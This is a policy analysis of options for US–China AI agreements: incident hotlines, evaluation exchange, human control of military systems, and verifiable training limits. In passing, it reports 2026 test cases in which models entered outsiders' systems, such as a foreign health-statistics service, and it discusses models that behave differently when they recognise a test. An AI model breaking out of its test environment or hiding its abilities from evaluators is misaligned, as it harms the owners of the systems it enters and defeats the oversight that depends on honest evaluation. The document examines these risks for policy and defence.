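The two governments could reach a narrow agreement without settling their disputes over chips and copying. Experts most often discuss four options: a working incident channel, an exchange of evaluations, rules on human control of military decisions, and limits on training or releasing models. An incident channel would mostly require definitions, while a limit on training would require verification methods that nobody has yet used on a rival's AI industry.

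### Staffing the incident channel

Trump and Xi have already agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification, and if officials in Washington keep quiet about an accident, Beijing can't accuse them of breaking a rule.

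Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the US and Chinese governments have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or what the country that receives one should do, according to EconoTimes. He cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, but warned that without such agreement, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The worry is realistic for hacking, because an AI agent that escaped from a test can leave much the same traces in a network as one sent by a spy agency.

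Neither government has announced which agency will handle its end of the channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh) suggests the State Department, supported by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), and China's foreign ministry, working with the internet regulator, the CAC. The diplomats would know how to pass on a message, and the technical agencies could judge what it meant. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which dates from a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union and sends arms control notices around the clock. A diplomat directs it, with a senior military officer as deputy. In an AI version, the deputy could come from the testing centre.

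This would be a sensible division of labour, though the testing centre had no permanent leader in November 2026 and economic officials have led the talks so far. Karson and Koh also hope that the CAC's technical staff could receive a warning without first sending it up the political chain. The record of other US–China hotlines gives some reason to doubt this. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. The line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, also found that Beijing rarely uses the agreed links in a crisis.

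Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. If Freeman is right, better equipment won't help much, but standing permission for junior staff to confirm basic facts would.

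Karson and Koh would have civilians run the channel and use it regularly for minor matters, so that staff know each other before an emergency. Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University would instead set up a military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's automated cyber defences could trigger the other's before anyone understood what had happened. A civilian office is better suited to handling an accident at a company, but would be poorly suited to reporting that a military program had just counterattacked.

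The nuclear model also has a weakness, which Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. A government knows what its own missiles did, but AI companies hold most of the information about AI incidents, so Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident until someone reports it. American rules rely mainly on voluntary cooperation, and some of the 2026 break-ins became public only because the companies reported themselves, in some cases months afterwards.

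The channel therefore needs each country to require companies to report serious incidents quickly to their own government. Karson and Koh accept that reporting systems are underdeveloped on both sides, but would start the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but planning a response is different from requiring companies to report incidents.

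### Three thresholds and the 2026 cases

During tests and training in 2026, several American models entered real systems that belonged to outsiders. In one case, an OpenAI model reached non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Whether such cases would have triggered a warning depends on the threshold the two governments choose:

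- **Harm done:** an AI system has caused serious damage.
- **Border crossed:** an AI system operated from one country has entered a system in another without permission.
- **Loss of control suspected:** a developer has reason to think that a model acted outside human direction, whether or not it did any damage.

| Type of case | Harm done | Border crossed | Loss of control suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
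| Model enters a company's system in its own country and does little damage | No | No | Yes |
| Model enters a foreign government's system but opens no personal records | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Model attacks an outside company, which has to defend itself | Perhaps | Depends on where the servers are | Yes |

A harm threshold would have covered few of these cases. It is the easiest to accept because it rarely requires anyone to admit a mistake, but a warning that comes after serious damage may be too late to prevent a misunderstanding. Karson and Koh's somewhat wider definition covers events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, so it could apply before the damage was complete. Most of the test cases would probably still not meet it.

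The border threshold would cover the Australian case only if it counted every foreign country. If it had counted only systems in China and the United States, Washington would have had no reason to notify Beijing. In either case, Australia needed the warning more than China did. Companies also often rent servers abroad, so investigators could need days to establish whether a model had crossed a border.

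"Suspected loss of control" covers everything in the table, though a lawyer could dispute this because a tester who could have disconnected the model at any moment had not lost control in the strict sense. The same event would count under Li Qiang's broader Chinese definition, which also covers systems that fail to follow people's intended objectives.

A wide threshold also produces many messages. Suppose American developers recorded 100 suspected cases in a year, only one of which caused serious harm. A duty officer in Beijing would get a warning every three or four days and would soon stop treating them as urgent. The United States would also have given a rival a running list of its companies' weaknesses.

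Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use, and the thresholds could determine which incidents belong in each. Suspected cases would go into a periodic summary, cross-border cases would prompt a same-day notice, and serious harm would prompt an immediate call. The same-day deadline would have to run from the day of discovery, because some companies discovered their break-ins late.

### What to disclose and how to respond

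Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, would limit the channel to establishing whether an AI anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and would leave blame until later. Qi's message template covers the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of faking, and the steps taken to contain the problem.

For a case like the Australian one, the sender could state that an agent run by an American company had entered a health network between certain hours, that the company had since disconnected it, and that nobody had found copies elsewhere. The message needn't name the model or explain how the agent got in. But a defender checking whether the same agent also entered a Chinese hospital's network needs something to search for, such as the network addresses and file fingerprints linked to the intrusion.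 Security companies often share these without publishing the method of attack, and an AI template could include them. A full account of the flaw would help the other side repair its systems, but it could also use that account to break into someone else's.

The receiver could promise to acknowledge the message within an hour, search its own networks and report what it found. It could also promise not to retaliate for a short, fixed period while it checked the explanation. This would be the hardest promise to obtain, because a government could use a false accident report to gain time for a real attack. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile, state-attributed incidents through other channels, but in the first few hours neither side may know what kind of incident it is facing. Keeping the delay short and letting the receiver defend its networks throughout would limit what a government could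 gain from a false report.

Researchers have already developed much of what is needed. Karson and Koh suggest basing the template on an OECD reporting framework and existing databases of AI incidents, and the agent monitors that Chinese laboratories have developed could help a company work out what went wrong. Agreed thresholds, reporting duties for companies and rehearsals are still missing. Experts could begin the rehearsals without waiting for the governments. Each side could write the notice it would have sent in a published 2026 case.

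### Exchanging and recognising evaluations

*AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Under mutual recognition, a Chinese laboratory would accept an American result in place of its own test, whereas in an exchange it would only read the result and decide how much to trust it. Governments recognise each other's inspections of some manufactured goods to spare exporters a second compulsory inspection. But American testing for severe AI risks is largely voluntary, and China's compulsory review mainly covers political content. Since either country has few required tests to waive, Zhou's proposal would have to begin with laboratories trusting each other's methods.

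*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a smaller first step, in which technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly and share how they test for cyberattacks, weapons misuse and dangerous failures. Neither side would offer concessions in return. The paper borrows the term "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe an approach in which each country would adopt good practices because they are useful at home, whether or not the other does too.

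Sheehan suggests two technical subjects in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026): how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (closed testing environments) that actually contain a model. Sandboxes look especially promising after the break-ins of 2026. Each government has an interest in keeping the other's experimental models contained, and better containment does little to make a model more capable.

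Any result that both countries rely on must be repeatable, which depends heavily on the number of tasks in the test. In the earlier example, a hacking test has 20 invented networks, and a model that breaks into six or more counts as dangerous. A model with a 35% chance of breaking into each network would break into seven on average, which is above the threshold, but about 25% of the time it would break into five or fewer by chance. If two honest laboratories each run the test once with identical tools, the chance that they reach different verdicts is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 37%. With 200 networks and a threshold of 60, that chance falls to about 11%.

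The laboratories could also agree in advance to repeat the test whenever a score falls close to the threshold. Repetition won't help if the model recognises the test and behaves well in both laboratories, because both would then get the same wrong result. Sheehan's first subject should therefore come before any formal recognition.

Access to the models is harder to arrange. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. In June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a safeguarded version called Fable. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but as of mid-July only approved American users could work with Mythos 5, so a Chinese laboratory could not have checked an American result for that model. A laboratory in a third country could test closed models for both sides if the models' owners trusted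 it.

On the Chinese side, the state tester CAICT would have to disclose the names of the models it tests, since nobody can recognise a result for an anonymous model. It would also have to run the tests for deception and loss of control that it added to its benchmark in February. The laboratories already share enough software and open-weight models to begin a trial comparison, but they lack an agreed set-up, enough tasks near the threshold, and a decision by either government on what should follow from a bad score.

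### Human control of military decisions

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes building on the leaders' 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by breaking weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, finding the specific risks at each one, and then having the two governments agree on red lines. The rules in this table illustrate what Sun's method could add, using an early-warning system as an example. They are not Sun's own text.

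| Step | What AI might do | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Report a missile launch from satellite data | A separate system that doesn't use the same model must confirm it |
| Assessment | Estimate whether the launch is an attack | Officers must see the original data as well as the estimate |
| Advice | Rank possible responses | The list must always include waiting for more information |
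| Decision | Nothing | Humans alone decide, as the leaders have already affirmed |
| Transmission | Route orders to the forces | AI may not create or change an order |

A near miss in spring 2026 shows why the earlier steps matter. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) cites CNN's account that an analyst had used a chatbot to combine public and secret information and write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake.

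People were involved in the decision throughout, so a rule requiring only human involvement would have changed nothing. Requiring officers to check AI-written intelligence against the original sources before acting on it might have stopped the operation much sooner. Each military could also easily adopt this requirement by itself, since nobody benefits from boarding the wrong ship.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues in AsiaOne that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems and also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Both rules assume that an attacker can tell which systems are nuclear, but as Al-Sayed notes, countries have already entangled their nuclear and conventional command systems. A government could tell its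 rival which networks to avoid, but doing so would also reveal its most valuable targets.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of machine autonomy. A usable definition would probably have to specify how much time a person has, what information they see and whether they can stop the system. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have done some of the preparatory work with their glossaries and hypothetical scenarios. Frontier safety papers help less, because most test general-purpose models rather than command systems or the officers who use them.

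Neither country could check the other's compliance without seeing inside its nuclear command, and Sun doubts that such openness is achievable soon. MacCarthy and Schonander think this matters little for a declaration. They believe that each country kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons in 2024 for its own reasons, and that the governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. A declaration without verification works for rules that protect the country that follows them, but it would work less well for a rule that slowed a military's response in a war, because each side would have a reason to cheat.

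### Limits on training or release

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, linked pacing to the September summit and argued that the two countries could help create more time to deal with the risks. But a government that slowed its own companies would want to know that its rival had slowed too.

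Counting chips is the most obvious way to verify compliance. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required American developers to report their runs. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and runs at 40% efficiency does about 3.1 × 10²¹ calculations in 90 days, so reaching the limit in that time would take about 32,000 chips. With 1,000 hidden chips, it would take almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore miss a fair number of chips and still rule out a large secret run.

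Checking a declared stock of chips is relatively easy. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 listed chips chosen at random has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. It is much harder to find chips that were never on the list, including smuggled chips and those that China makes itself. The limit would also become less effective over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds in a year, a developer could soon reach the same ability with about 11,000 chips.

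Inspecting data centres would help to find undeclared chips. A group of 32,000 chips draws nearly 50 megawatts, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and satellites can often spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment of a site that size. A developer could spread the work over several smaller sites, though this would slow it down. A data centre training a model also looks much the same from outside as one running models for customers. Inspectors on site could learn more from how the chips are connected, but no agreement gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

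To prove what it had trained, a developer could save snapshots of the model throughout training, along with a record of the data. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, rerun them and check that each one led to the next snapshot. If the developer had falsified 1% of 100,000 intervals, rerunning 300 would give about a 95% chance of catching it, using 0.3% of the original computing. But a snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters can take more than ten terabytes, so keeping all 100,000 would require about an exabyte of storage. Small differences between machines can also stop a rerun from matching exactly. The inspector would need access to the developer's weights and data, probably in a secure facility that both sides trusted, and could still miss a separate run on undeclared chips.

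| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The largest run that the declared chips allow | Undeclared chips and better training methods | Sampling is simple, but there is no shared inventory |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Where large data centres are | What the computers are doing | Usable now for large sites |
| Inspection on site | Whether declared chips are present and how they are connected | Other sites | Practical methods exist, but no right of entry |
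| Rerunning parts of training | Whether a declared run matches its record | A second, secret run | Research stage for the largest models |
| Reporting features built into chips | Where a chip is or how its owner uses it | Older chips and tampering | Early, with little trust between the two countries |

Together, these methods could probably reveal a very large training run, though perhaps not quickly. They are less suited to detecting automated AI research, which *Pacing the Frontier* aims to slow down. This research can consist of thousands of small experiments run by AI agents, and from the outside these experiments look like ordinary commercial use.

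Open weights further complicate a training limit. Once a developer publishes a strong model's weights, anyone, including people in countries outside the agreement, can improve it with far less computing than it took to train. A limit on release is much easier to monitor than a limit on training because a breach would be obvious within hours, but by then nobody could reverse it. Inspectors would therefore have to test each model before release, along with versions retrained to remove its safeguards.

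Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, find that China lacks adequate means to assess open models or track where they spread. They propose a permanent national centre to do both and three risk tiers based on a model's abilities and distribution, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. A release limit could cover only the top tier, models that would pose a serious threat if criminals obtained them, but it would still affect mostly Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and note that Washington encourages open models at home.

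A training limit at a fixed level would stop the leader first, so combining it with a release limit might look fairer. MacCarthy and Schonander reject such trade-offs at this stage. The Carnegie Endowment also opposes any deal that would loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, makes the harsher objection that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. This is hard to reconcile with McGuire's observation that Beijing has refused substantive arms control with Washington, unless China wants only agreements that nobody can check. Either way, the objection is a reason to insist on verification. At the Brookings event that China Daily covered, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control is the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack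 the data for it.

### What the experts propose, and how the four compare

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Cai Cuihong of Fudan and Kyle Chan of Brookings favour starting small, but they would draw the boundaries differently. Xiao proposes technical exchanges on evaluation, scenario exercises, shared terminology and incident communication, which closely match the first two candidates. Xiao is particularly worried that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and parallel exercises would help prevent this.

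*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai sets three conditions: reciprocity, a bounded scope and openness to other countries. An exchange of tests fits the first condition, but reciprocity would be difficult to achieve while the strongest American models remain closed to Chinese testers. Cai's second condition is that governments shouldn't use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. A release limit would be hard to reconcile with that. Openness conflicts with Karson and Koh's design, which limits the incident channel to two countries to keep it fast and simple. The governments could perhaps satisfy both by keeping the channel bilateral and publishing the template for other countries to use.

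Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which the governments start by sharing limited information about a few incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. This avoids long negotiations over what each side must disclose, but it also lets either side withhold the most important incidents. Chan thinks the dialogue's official status matters in itself, because Chinese institutions need approval from the top before they can engage.

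| Candidate | Technical readiness (1 = most ready) | Political cost (1 = lowest) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 1 | 1 | Companies hold the information |
| Exchange of evaluations | 2 | 3 | Access to closed models and fear of leaks |
| Human control of military decisions | 3 | 2 | Nobody can check command systems |
| Limits on training or release | 4 | 4 | Verification, and unequal effects on the two countries |

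The order of the middle two is debatable. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in the nuclear field may offer more room for agreement than other areas of AI, even though traditional arms control is failing. The leaders' willingness to endorse human control supports this, and a promise about nuclear weapons gives away no commercial secrets. But such a promise is easy to make partly because neither side can check it. If Sun's detailed rules led to questions about how each country's warning systems work, they could easily become politically harder to accept than comparing tests on a model that anyone can download.
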